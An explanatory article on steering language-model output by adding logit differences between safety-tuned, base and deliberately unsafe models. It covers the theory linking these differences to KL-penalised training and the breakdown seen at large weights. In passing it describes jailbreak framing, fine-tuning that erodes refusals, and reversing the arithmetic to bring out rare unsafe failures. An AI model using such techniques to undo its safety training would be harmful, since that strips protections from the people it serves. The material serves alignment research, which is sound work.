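# Combining the outputs of safety-tuned and untuned language models during text generation

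## How two or three models can share the choice of each word

A language model writes by scoring every possible next word, choosing one, and repeating the process. Developers normally change a model's behaviour by retraining the network that computes these scores. The methods described here leave the network unchanged and adjust the scores instead. At every word, the software also runs one or two other models on the same text. It then adds a multiple of the difference between two models' scores to the scores of the model whose text the user sees. If one model tends to refuse requests for help with fraud and another tends to comply, subtracting the second model's scores from the first's gives a difference that pushes the text towards a refusal. *DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) set out the form of this rule that later papers adopted.

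### From scores to a word

The pieces of text that a model scores are tokens, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define as words or parts of words. In English most tokens are roughly whole words; one German sentence of twelve words in their textbook comes to 27 tokens. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and for every token in it the network puts out one number, the logit. Logits can be positive or negative. To turn them into probabilities, a function called softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

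probability of a token = exp(its logit) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens. The logits 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 10 to all four would change nothing. A gap of 1 always makes the higher-scoring token about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

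The software then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, which tends to give generic and repetitive text, so most systems sample, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. Before the softmax, the software divides all the logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 44% to 59%, and temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the text and repeats the computation until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply.

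### Base, safety-tuned and further-trained models

A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may respond to an instruction by writing another one like it. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model produced a similar instruction about gravity. Developers therefore train the base model further on instructions paired with good responses, including refusals of illegal or immoral requests. They then usually train it on preferences, with one chosen and one rejected response to the same prompt. In an example that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public dataset, a parent going out to a film wants the chatbot to impersonate them in a chat with a daughter who is home alone. The chosen response begins with "Sorry" and the rejected one with "Sure". This training raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the result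 is a safety-tuned model.

Many organisations train a safety-tuned model further on their own material, such as medical or legal text. This can undo part of its safety training, even if nothing in the new material is harmful. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) cites a finding by Qi and colleagues that even a small set of benign task examples can erode it. In *ALIGNBEAM*, Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) describe this loss in specialist models, such as a medical model that will answer questions about drug abuse if they read like clinical queries.

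A jailbreak exploits the same fragility through a prompt written to make a safety-tuned model answer a request it would normally refuse, for example by wrapping the request in a story or in professional language. Researchers measure resistance with the attack success rate, the share of harmful or jailbreak prompts that draw a harmful reply. A model that refused every prompt would have a perfect score of zero but be useless, so the better papers also measure over-refusal, which is declining a harmless request, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, because it resembles a harmful one. A model that produces gibberish can also have a low attack success rate, because a judge will usually mark gibberish as harmless. Chawla and colleagues therefore use explicit refusals as their main measure.

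### The rule

Three roles recur. The steered model is the one whose logits the method adjusts. The expert is a model with more of the wanted behaviour, and the anti-expert a model with less of it. One model can fill two of the roles. At each step:

new logits = steered logits + α × (expert logits − anti-expert logits)

The part in brackets is the logit difference, which has a separate value for each token. The weight α sets how much of it to add. At α = 0, the steered model writes as it would alone.

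All the models read the same text, which is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. After the software draws a token from the combined logits, it appends that token to the text for every model and recomputes all the logits. The anti-expert therefore never writes its own reply. If the first token is "Sorry", the anti-expert next scores continuations of a reply that begins with "Sorry", even if that opening was very improbable under the anti-expert alone.

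The subtraction is done token by token, so the models need the same vocabulary, with the thousandth number in each list standing for the same token. Models from one family usually share a vocabulary, but models from different developers often do not. Chawla and colleagues work around this mismatch by turning the second model's 50 most likely tokens into text and re-encoding them in the first model's vocabulary.

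Suppose that a user has asked for help with a fraud and that the reply can begin with only three tokens. (The numbers are invented.)

| First token | Steered logit | Expert logit | Anti-expert logit | Logit difference | New logit at α = 1 | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 1 | 3 | 1 | +2 | 3 | 9% | 63% |
| Sure | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 67% | 14% |
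| The | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 | 24% | 23% |

The logit of "The" doesn't change because the expert and the anti-expert give it the same score. Its probability falls by about one percentage point only because the logits of the other two words have changed. This is reasonable, since a reply that starts with "The" could still turn out to be safe or unsafe, and the models will also score the next token.

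At α = 0.5 the probabilities are 30%, 39% and 30%, and "Sure" is still the most likely word. "Sorry" overtakes it at a weight of about 0.57. Under greedy decoding, every reply would open with "Sure" below that weight and with "Sorry" above it. Under sampling the change is gradual, and at α = 1 about one reply in seven still begins with "Sure". At α = 2 that falls to roughly one in 160, and the probability of "Sorry" is 95%.

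The same rule can be written as a multiplication, because adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities:

new probability ∝ steered probability × (expert probability ÷ anti-expert probability)^α

The sign ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to 100%. In the example, the expert alone would give "Sorry" 74% and the anti-expert 14%, a ratio of 5.2. For "Sure" the figures are 10% and 63%, a ratio of 0.16, and for "The" they are 16% and 23%, a ratio of 0.71. Multiplying the steered model's 9%, 67% and 24% by these ratios and rescaling gives 63%, 14% and 23%, as before. This form shows more clearly that a token ends up likely if the steered model already gave it a fair chance and the expert rates it well above the anti-expert.

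A ratio can also be large when both of its parts are tiny, and it is then a poor guide to which token is sensible. To guard against this in DExperts, Liu and colleagues keep only the steered model's more probable tokens before applying the rule. As a result, the expert cannot bring back a discarded token, even if it is the first word of a refusal.

### Three arrangements

Most of the published methods differ in which models they put into the three roles.

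A small safety-tuned model (the expert) and the small base model it came from (the anti-expert) can together steer a much larger base model. For Meta's Llama 2 models, *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) writes this as Llama-2-base 70B + (Llama-2-chat 7B − Llama-2-base 7B), with sizes in billions of parameters. The paper calls the part in brackets the "behavior delta", meaning the change that training made to the small model. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses the same arrangement and calls it proxy-tuning.

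In one arrangement, the safety-tuned model is both the steered model and the expert, and the anti-expert is a model that someone has deliberately made harmful. The anti-expert's most likely tokens then indicate what to avoid. *CARE* (2025) examines a version in which the anti-expert is an "uncensored" copy of the safety-tuned model, running under an unsafe system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's text).

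**A model contrasted with its own earlier version.** The same model again serves as both the steered model and the expert, and the anti-expert is that model before some stage of training. The logit difference reflects what that stage changed, and a positive weight exaggerates the change. If the stage was safety training, the result should be more cautious than the model the developers trained. The method exaggerates bad changes as well as good ones. *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses it to make unwanted side effects of training common enough to notice.

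### One rule, several notations

Papers on the third arrangement often measure from the earlier model instead of the tuned one. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, mix the two sets of logits as λ × tuned + (1 − λ) × reference, where the reference is the model before preference training. Rearranged, this is

reference + λ × (tuned − reference)

so that λ = 0 gives the reference model, λ = 1 the tuned model, and values in between a blend. Above 1 comes extrapolation: the result lies beyond the tuned model, further from the reference. Goodfire starts at the other end, with tuned + α × (tuned − reference). Getting from the reference to the tuned model already takes one full difference, and α adds more, so λ = 1 + α. A weight of 0.3 in Goodfire's notation is a λ of 1.3. Any positive α is extrapolation when the tuned model is the steered one. If the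 reference model is the steered one, λ and α are simply equal, and a weight of 1 reproduces the tuned model exactly.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, reverse the arithmetic. They start with the model from before safety training and shift its word choices away from the tuned model's, in order to see failures that the training has made rare.

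| Notation | Earlier model | Tuned model | Beyond the tuned model | Undoing the training and going further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ, Liu and colleagues on realignment | 0 | 1 | above 1 | below 0 |
| α, Goodfire | −1 | 0 | above 0 | below −1 |
| α, Reichherzer and colleagues | 0 | −1 | below −1 | above 0 |

Two other formulas look similar but do not convert as directly to the general rule. *CARE* writes the contrast as expert − α × anti-expert, without adding a matching amount of the expert back. The multipliers sum to 1 − α instead of 1, which flattens the distribution as a high temperature would. At α = 0.5, this equals the general rule with a weight of 1 and a temperature of 2. Chawla and colleagues also use α, but as the weight in an average of two models' probabilities, with no anti-expert. An average always lies between the two models' probabilities, so it cannot extrapolate.

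Even within one notation, the same weight can have different effects on different models. Reichherzer and colleagues point out that one unit of α is the whole change made by one particular training run. That change is small for a lightly trained model and large for a heavily trained one.

### Why not simply retrain

Retraining is sometimes impossible because the parameters of many commercial models are private. Liu and colleagues designed proxy-tuning to need only the model's output scores, though some services limit even that by revealing the scores of just a few top tokens. In other cases, retraining is possible but expensive. Training a 7-billion-parameter model costs far less than training one ten times the size, and suitable small models are often already free to download.

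Developers can also adjust the weight after training. Preference training has a setting for how far the model may move from its starting point, and developers usually find a good value by training several models and comparing them. With the realignment method of Liu and colleagues, they can try many values on one trained model, or use different values for different users and tasks. An organisation that has further trained a model on medicine can try to restore the lost refusals without another round of training that might damage the medical knowledge.

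Combining models takes extra time and memory whenever they generate text. Two models of equal size take about twice the time and memory of one. Adding a small pair to a large model takes much less, since each token needs one pass through the large model and two through small ones, and Mitchell and colleagues note that the overhead becomes negligible as the gap in size grows. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) removes this overhead by training a single model to imitate the mixed distribution, but this again requires a training run.

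## Why adding a logit difference resembles safety training

The usual justification for expecting a doubled difference between two models to produce something like heavier training rather than noise starts from a mathematical description of preference training in which the ideal result has an exact formula. In their paper on realignment, Liu and colleagues used that formula to show that raising the weight on the difference is equivalent, under certain assumptions, to retraining with a smaller penalty for moving away from the reference model. Their proof applies to whole replies, but the software picks one token at a time.

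### Training as a trade-off

Preference training needs a score for every reply, the reward, which is high for replies that people prefer. A model that pursues reward alone tends to find strange replies that score well, and it loses fluency. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is the average, over the replies that the new model writes, of log(new probability ÷ reference probability). Training then tries to maximise

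average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference

A large β keeps the model close to the reference, and a small β lets it move far. If training could give each reply any probability at all, the best choice would be

ideal probability of a reply = reference probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible replies to that prompt add up to 100%.

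Suppose a request for help with a fraud has only two possible replies, a refusal and a set of instructions, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 20% and 80%. (The numbers in the worked examples here are invented.) The refusal has a reward of 1 and the instructions 0. At β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the refusal's probability by exp(2), about 7.4, which brings it to 65% after rescaling. At β = 0.25, the multiplier is exp(4), about 55, and the refusal's probability rises to 93%. The probability of the instructions never reaches zero, because the formula only reweights what the reference model might write.

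In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) derived the formula for language models from earlier work on control. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a short proof that no other distribution does as well. The training objective can be rearranged into a constant, β × log Z, minus β times the KL divergence between the model and the ideal distribution. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so only the ideal distribution maximizes the objective. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) reaches the same result by setting the derivative for each possible reply to zero.

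### Reading the reward off two models

The formula also works backwards. Given the reference model and an ideally tuned model, one can solve for the reward:

reward = β × log(tuned probability ÷ reference probability) + β × log Z

In the example with β = 0.5, the probability of the refusal rose from 20% to 65%, so its first term is 0.59. The probability of the instructions fell from 80% to 35%, so their first term is −0.41. The two terms differ by 1, as the original rewards do. The second term adds 0.41 to both, which gives the original rewards of 1 and 0.

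Nobody can compute Z for a real model, since it is a sum over every possible reply. But Z depends only on the prompt, so it shifts the rewards of all replies to that prompt equally and doesn't change which of two replies has the higher reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) relies on this to train a model on pairs of chosen and rejected replies without a separate reward model. The first term alone is the implicit reward.

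Mitchell and colleagues point out that the implicit reward exists for any tuned model and any reference model, however the developers produced the tuned model. Every tuned model is the ideal result of training on its own implicit reward. This is true by construction, so it holds even if that reward doesn't resemble what the developers wanted.

### What the weight does to β

Suppose that the developers now want to know what half the penalty would have given them. Replacing β with β/2 in the formula doubles the exponent, which squares exp(reward ÷ β). Apart from the constant Z, that quantity is the ratio of tuned to reference probability, which is already known. For any multiple λ, therefore,

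probability after training at strength β/λ ∝ reference probability × (tuned probability ÷ reference probability)^λ

In the fraud example, the ratios at β = 0.5 are 3.24 for the refusal and 0.44 for the instructions. If we square them, multiply by 20% and 80% respectively, and rescale, the refusal gets 93%, the same as under the original formula at β = 0.25. The developers need only the two models' probabilities, not the reward or β. A λ of 10 corresponds to a tenth of the original penalty, and a λ of 0.5 to twice the original penalty. At λ = 0 the penalty is infinite, and the result is the reference model.

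To use this during generation, Liu and colleagues apply the same expression to each next token instead of each whole reply, and rescale over the vocabulary at every step. They then prove that the result is their linear mix of logits, λ × tuned + (1 − λ) × reference, because multiplying probabilities amounts to adding logits. The proof doesn't show that this token rule is equivalent to the formula for whole replies, and Liu and colleagues describe it as an approximation of that formula.

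When λ is between 0 and 1, there is a second justification that doesn't depend on reward. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses distributions that stay as close as possible to several models at once. If closeness is measured by a weighted sum of KL divergences to the models, the closest distribution is a product of the models' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. With two models and weights λ and 1 − λ, this is the expression above. The result requires positive weights, but the reference model's weight is negative when λ is above 1, so only the argument from reward supports extrapolation.

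### An optimum for each token

*Logit Grafting*, a 2026 conference paper, uses a pair of small models to steer a larger one. It presents the result as the unique optimum of an objective with a reward and a KL penalty, which would make the weight α interpretable.

For a single token, with the text before it fixed, this follows from the same formula if each token is treated as a complete reply, with its logit difference as the reward and 1/α as β. The earlier example with "Sorry", "Sure" and "The", where the logit differences were +2, −1.5 and 0 and α was 1, provides a check. The combined distribution scores 0.06 on average reward minus KL divergence from the steered model. Leaving the steered model alone scores −0.82. Always writing "Sorry" earns the highest possible reward, 2, but has a KL penalty of 2.41, for a total of −0.41.

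This result holds regardless of how the models were trained, and also when the difference comes from models of another size. But its reward is simply the logit difference, so if the difference were random numbers, the mix would still be the unique optimum for that random reward. In this result, α sets the trade-off between following the difference and staying near the steered model. The result does not establish that the difference tracks safety, or that the best choice at each token produces the best reply.

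### Whole replies and single tokens

This does not always hold, as a small example shows. Every reply has two tokens, an opening (A or B) and an ending (X or Y). The reference model gives each option a 50% probability at both steps. The tuned model differs only after opening A, where it chooses X 90% of the time and Y 10%.

| Reply | Reference | Tuned | Exact rule at λ = 2 | Token rule at λ = 2 |
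|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, X | 25% | 45% | 61% | 49% |
| A, Y | 25% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| B, X | 25% | 25% | 19% | 25% |
| B, Y | 25% | 25% | 19% | 25% |
| Both replies that open with A | 50% | 50% | 62% | 50% |

The exact rule squares the ratio of tuned to reference probability for each whole reply. The ratios are 1.8 for A, X and 0.2 for A, Y, and 1 for both replies that open with B, so the squares are 3.24, 0.04, 1 and 1. After rescaling, opening A has a probability of about 62%. The token rule is applied to the opening first, where both models give the two openings the same probabilities, so the logit difference is zero and doubling it has no effect. A larger weight doesn't help, since the token rule still gives A 50%, while the exact rule gives it 90% at λ = 5 and 99% at λ = 10.

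Once the opening is A, both rules select X about 99% of the time. They differ only in how often they select A, the opening that makes a good ending available.

Because the reference model here gives every option the same probability at each step, the token rule at λ = 2 is the same as sampling from the tuned model at a temperature of 0.5. Separate research on reasoning has compared lowering the temperature with raising the probabilities of whole replies to a power. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that the two are not equivalent. *Power-SMC* (2026) attributes the difference to rescaling, which the temperature rule does at every token and the whole-reply rule does only once, over complete replies. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves that the two rules differ by a factor for each token that reflects how likely its future continuations are, and that they coincide at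 the last token. In a two-token example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), the model prefers one opening by 60% to 40% and also concentrates its probability on fewer continuations after that opening. The less likely opening has a probability of 31% at a temperature of 0.5 but only 21% under the exact rule, which applies the power to whole replies.

### Where the look-ahead goes wrong

The token rule does have some foresight, because the tuned model has it. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show what the difference at a single token contains when training has reached its optimum:

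β × log(tuned ÷ reference) = reward at this token + change in the value of what can follow

In much preference training, the reward arrives only when the reply is complete, so the first term is zero until the end. Each earlier difference therefore estimates how much its token raises the expected reward for the complete reply.

The forecast depends on β, however, so multiplying the old forecast by λ does not give the correct forecast for the new penalty. An opening's value is the ratio of tuned to reference probability for each ending, averaged over the endings that the reference model would write. For opening A the ratios are 1.8 and 0.2, which average 1, the same as for B. At half the penalty, the exact rule squares the ratios before averaging them. The squares, 3.24 and 0.04, average 1.64, which against B's 1 gives the 62%. The token rule squares after averaging, so A's value is still 1,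 the same as B's.

For λ above 1, the average of the powers is never smaller than the power of the average, so the token rule undervalues an opening more when its endings differ more widely in reward. A neutral opening such as "The" might lead either to a firm refusal or to full instructions. A model retrained with a weaker penalty might choose that opening more often, because it would be very likely to refuse afterward, but the token rule doesn't account for this. If the tuned model and the reference differ only in their choice of first token, all the endings of a given opening have the same probability ratio between the two models, and the token rule is exact at every weight. Refusals that begin with "Sorry" are closer to that condition than refusals that emerge halfway through a reply.

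Chan and colleagues found a large gap between multiplying the probabilities of whole strings and multiplying token by token in GPT-2, a real but old and small model. They multiplied its predictions for the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", hoping to get people who were both. The token-level product gave too much weight to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." compared with the whole-string product. The word "a" is likely after both prompts, so the token-level product favors it at the first step, even though it doesn't lead to a useful answer. The researchers also scored 200 completions under the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". Those scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the whole-string product and a correlation statistically indistinguishable from zero (0.09) with the token-level product.

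That experiment combined two prompts with equal positive weights, so the size of its error doesn't indicate how large the error would be when a safety-tuned model is combined with its own reference. Two such models usually agree on most tokens. Liu and colleagues found that their token rule generally performed much like models they had retrained, even at some weights above 1.

The exact rule is impractical because its rescaling requires a sum over every possible reply. Chan and colleagues approximate it by generating many partial replies in parallel, weighting each to correct for the token-level error, and periodically dropping the poor ones and copying the good ones. The result approaches the exact distribution as the number of partial replies grows, but generating more of them takes more computation. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports on a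 related problem, sampling replies in proportion to a power of their whole-reply probability, and finds that samplers designed for it do not match the target distribution with realistic amounts of computation.

### Exact at a weight of 1, if the reference is the same

At λ = 1, the token rule is exact. Multiplying the reference probability by tuned ÷ reference gives the tuned probability, which already adds up to 100% over the vocabulary and needs no rescaling. This holds at every token, so the whole reply is generated exactly as the tuned model would generate it. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) writes this in logits as tuned = base + (tuned − base). The rule is also exact at λ = 0, but it is an approximation at other values of λ.

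When a small tuned and untuned pair steers a large base model, the large model's probabilities don't cancel the ratio's denominator, even at a weight of 1, because the denominator comes from the small untuned model. The resulting probabilities no longer add up to 100%. Mitchell and colleagues note that the formula for whole replies then needs its own rescaling term, which they approximate token by token.

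Openings A and B show the effect. Let the small pair be the two models in the table, and suppose the large base model is also 50/50 over the opening and after B, but already prefers X by 80% to 20% after A. The ratios 1.8 and 0.2 then average 1.48 instead of 1, and the exact rule at a weight of 1 gives A about 60%. If the large model instead prefers Y by 80% to 20% after A, the average is 0.52 and A gets about 34%. The token rule gives A 50% in both cases.

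The method also makes a more basic approximation by using the small pair's logit difference in place of the change that training would have made to the large model. The two may not match. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025), which applies the same arithmetic to models trained on different data, states that some weight and some small pair can recover the target model perfectly if the target differs from the large model by a linear shift in logits. Otherwise, perfect recovery is not guaranteed.

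In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured how closely such logit differences agree across model sizes. They used pairs of Qwen-2.5 models, one with reinforcement learning on mathematics and one without, so their results concern reasoning, not safety. They computed the logit differences of several pairs on the same 50 solutions and compared their directions. More of the benefit of training carried over when the directions were more similar. The difference from a 7-billion-parameter pair gave a 14-billion-parameter base model, on average, 84% of the improvement from training it directly, but gave a 32-billion-parameter model only 63%. With a 14-billion-parameter pair, the 32-billion-parameter model got 85%.

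### If the tuned model is not the ideal one

Real training doesn't reach the ideal distribution, because it adjusts the parameters of a particular network on a finite set of examples and stops at some point. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) builds its theory on the same formula and calls it a "simplifying assumption".

Some training is not designed to reach this ideal. When developers train a model to imitate example refusals, there is no explicit reward and no β. DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, uses a reward but no KL penalty. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DAPO to its base model on competition mathematics, and reports almost no change at more than 83% of token positions. For a model trained with SimpleRL, a method with stricter constraints, the figure was over 98%. So a tuned model can stay close to its reference at most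 tokens even without a KL penalty. One can still multiply the logit difference for a model trained without this penalty, but β/λ no longer corresponds to a training run that anyone could carry out.

Imperfect training also leaves errors in the ratio of tuned to reference probability, and applying the weight λ raises the whole ratio, errors included, to that power. If training made one reply 1.5 times too likely, then at λ = 3 that error becomes a factor of 1.5 cubed, or about 3.4. Retraining with a third of the penalty would introduce new errors, but it wouldn't cube the existing ones.

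*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared implicit rewards with conventional reward models, which developers train only to score replies. In five tests on data unlike the training data, the implicit rewards were on average 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply, and 7% less accurate in the worst case.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced much of the weakness to sensitivity to wording. They trained both kinds of reward on the same preference data, starting from six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The implicit rewards did worse than the other kind when the researchers paraphrased or translated the replies, but as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. Their analysis suggests that rewording causes problems because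 training that raises the implicit reward of one reply may not raise, and may even lower, the reward of another reply with the same meaning. A large weight could therefore strengthen a model's preference for the particular phrases in its training refusals more than its preference for refusing.

These accuracy figures are for choosing the better of two replies. Extrapolation is harder because the exponent acts on the size of each ratio, so the size must be right as well as the ranking. A good ranking also doesn't guarantee good replies. Razin and colleagues trained a model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. Its implicit reward picked the correct route over an incorrect one 99% of the time on new graphs, yet the model never produced a correct route. Training had raised the ratio for correct routes, but their starting probability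 was so low that they still never appeared.

The reward may also be wrong, and more exact sampling cannot fix that. Suppose the people who rated replies slightly favoured refusing any question that mentions poison, including harmless ones about storing garden chemicals. Suppose also that the reference model refuses such a question 2% of the time and the tuned model 6%, and that refusing and answering are the only two replies. Tuning has then multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 3.1. At λ = 3 the rule cubes that factor, which raises the refusal rate to 38%. An exact sampler would give the same figure, because a model ideally retrained on that reward with a third of the penalty would refuse just as often.

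## How the weight is chosen and what happens when it is too large

The theory ties the weight to the strength of a training penalty but does not give a best value for either, so researchers choose the weight by convention or by experiment. In the fraud example, a weight of 2 brings the probability of "Sorry" to 95%, and a weight of 3 would bring it to 99%. The example gives no reason to stop there because it has only three tokens and covers only the start of the reply. Large weights do much of their damage in the rest of the vocabulary, which has tens of thousands of tokens in a real model, and later in the reply, which can run for hundreds of tokens after the first.

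### Setting the weight

Many researchers leave the weight at 1, as Liu and colleagues do in the main proxy-tuning experiments and Mitchell and colleagues do when they steer a large model with a pair of small ones. The large model then receives exactly the change that training made to the small one, and the weight needs no tuning. Contrasting a tuned model with its own reference requires a different weight, because a weight of 1 only reproduces the tuned model. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2025) used a fixed weight of 4 for such a contrast, the value that had worked best across several settings.

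A second option is to try several weights on a set of held-out prompts and keep the best. In their paper on realignment, Liu and colleagues recommend this partly because it reduces the compute needed for retraining, since a developer retrains only at the penalties that match the most promising weights. The final model then takes no more compute to run than an ordinary model.

Users can also adjust the weight to control the model's behaviour. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, still lists blending a model's logits with a reference model's among the current ways of controlling alignment during generation. Mitchell and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 2 7B only to be helpful and another only to be harmless, then mixed the two logit differences in proportions that add up to 1. Changing the proportions smoothly traded helpfulness for harmlessness, as judged by GPT-4,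 and adding the same mixture to the 70B base model gave a better trade-off. This method never extrapolates, since it only averages the effects of the two training runs.

The weight can change from one token to the next. SafeDecoding, for example, applies it only to the first few tokens of a reply. Other methods adapt it to the prompt to avoid needless refusals.

### Extrapolated and retrained models compared

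To test how well adjusting the weight λ can replace retraining, Liu and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts with a penalty of β = 0.1. They generated summaries at λ = 0.5, 2/3, 1, 2, 5 and 10, and for each value trained a separate model at the matching penalty, from 0.2 down to 0.01. All the models were T5-Large, which is tiny by today's standards. Google's PaLM 2 compared the summaries of 1,000 posts in pairs.

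The realigned and retrained models had similar win rates, even in the extrapolated range. Some weights above 1 also beat the original tuned model, which suggests that β = 0.1 had constrained the training too much. When the researchers instead tuned the summariser with direct preference optimization, using the same task and nominal penalty, the best weight was below 1. The best weight therefore depended on the training method.

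A second measure was less favourable. Liu and colleagues took pairs of summaries that people had already ranked and counted how often a model gave the preferred one a higher average log-probability per token. The realigned and retrained models had similar results at small weights but diverged as λ rose. The two findings are compatible because the PaLM 2 evaluation used only the summaries that each model wrote, whereas the second measure depends on the probabilities a model assigns to other people's text. Two models can write equally good summaries and still assign different probabilities to many other summaries. A realigned model with a large weight may therefore be a fair guide to the quality of a retrained model's output even when the two models' probabilities differ greatly.

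### From a warning to broken text

Liu and colleagues also asked Zephyr-7B, an open chat model from 2023, how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 0, which gives the model before preference training, the reply listed the steps. At λ = 1/6, the reply condemned criminal activity but still gave a general overview. At λ = 1, which gives the tuned model, the reply advised strongly against the idea and mentioned the legal consequences. At λ = 10, the reply was still a warning, but some words ran together, as in "Intentionaluse".

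This is one illustrative prompt, so it does not show how often either change happens. The attack success rate would not capture the broken text, because a judge would count the last reply as safe.

A broader test used MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions that GPT-4 marks out of 10. Liu and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2. Zephyr scored about as high at 1 as at any other value, and nearly as high at 0.5. When they retrained the model with the penalty matching 0.5, it scored 7.23, compared with 7.37 for the original, but kept more of its ability at school mathematics. A lower weight was arguably better for this model.

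In another experiment, PaLM 2, trained with a reward for avoiding invented content, had to turn a list of arguments for and against a proposal into natural prose without adding anything. Given arguments about forgiving student loans, the model at λ = 0.011 added a claim about low-income borrowers that was not on the list. At λ = 2 it gave both arguments accurately in readable sentences. At λ = 5 it copied the two arguments word for word and joined them with stray characters, including "301" and "text20". The copying follows from the reward because it avoids adding content, but no reward for accurate prose would favour the stray characters.

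Too much weight can also make a model less useful even when its text stays fluent. Liu and colleagues varied the proxy-tuning weight from 0.2 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of truthful answers kept rising with the weight. The share of informative answers peaked at 0.4, less than half the usual default, and then fell, perhaps because the model increasingly declined to answer. A refusal contains no false claim, so it can count as truthful. A developer who looked only at truthfulness would therefore choose the highest weight tested and get fewer informative answers than at 0.4.

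### Why the text breaks down

Suppose the vocabulary in the fraud example has a fourth token, a stray fragment such as "text20". The steered model gives it a logit of −6, so it would open about one reply in 12,000. Suppose also that, through an accident of training, the expert scores it 3 points above the anti-expert. The difference for "Sorry" is 2.

| Weight | Sorry | Sure | The | Stray fragment |
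|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 67% | 24% | 0.008% |
| 1 | 63% | 14% | 23% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 94% | 0.6% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 88% | under 0.01% | 0.01% | 12% |
| 7 | 50% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 50% |
| 10 | 5% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 95% |

Each token's new logit changes linearly with the weight, with a slope equal to the token's logit difference between the two models. At a large enough weight, the token with the largest difference becomes the most likely, however unlikely it was at the start. With tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary, a single unsuitable token with a larger difference than every sensible one would be enough to spoil the output.

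Rare tokens are the most likely to show large differences in log-probability between the two models. If the reference model gives a word a probability of 50%, training can at most double it, which raises its log-probability by only 0.7. A token with a probability of one in a million can become a hundred times more likely, a rise of 4.6, and still almost never appear in the tuned model's own text. Berdoz and colleagues point out that preference datasets are fairly small, so these ratios are unreliable for improbable tokens. They also note that both models already give ordinary grammatical words a high probability, so the ratio for those words is close to 1 and a large weight favors other tokens over them. This may partly explain why extrapolated text becomes ungrammatical as well as cluttered with stray tokens.

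A large λ also amplifies random errors in the logits. If the tuned and reference logits each have an independent error of typical size 1, the error in the realignment mixture is typically √(λ² + (1 − λ)²). That is 0.7 at λ = 0.5, where averaging cancels some of the error, but 2.2 at λ = 2 and 13.5 at λ = 10. Errors that the two models share do not grow, because the multipliers λ and 1 − λ sum to 1. In the credit card demonstration, Liu and colleagues stored both models at only 4 bits per parameter to save memory, and the rounding may have added to the damage at λ = 10.

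Small risks at each token also add up. At a weight of 2, the stray fragment has about a 1 in 160 chance of being sampled. If every position in a 200-token reply had a similar fragment, the reply would have a 72% chance of containing at least one, compared with 27% at a weight of 1 and 2% without steering.

Once a fragment appears, it becomes part of every model's input. The logit difference was informative because both models had been trained on text roughly like the text they were scoring, but neither was trained on much that resembles a warning with "text20" in the middle. After the fragment, each model's scores become less reliable and the difference between them becomes noisier. The weight again multiplies this noise, which makes another fragment more likely than the first was.

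Two studies from 2026 are relevant, although neither combines a safety-tuned language model with its reference. In *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026) apply the same arithmetic to models that generate images and video. They explain that the ratio between two models is meaningful only for material that both cover, and that beyond this it "degenerates to unconstrained network extrapolation".

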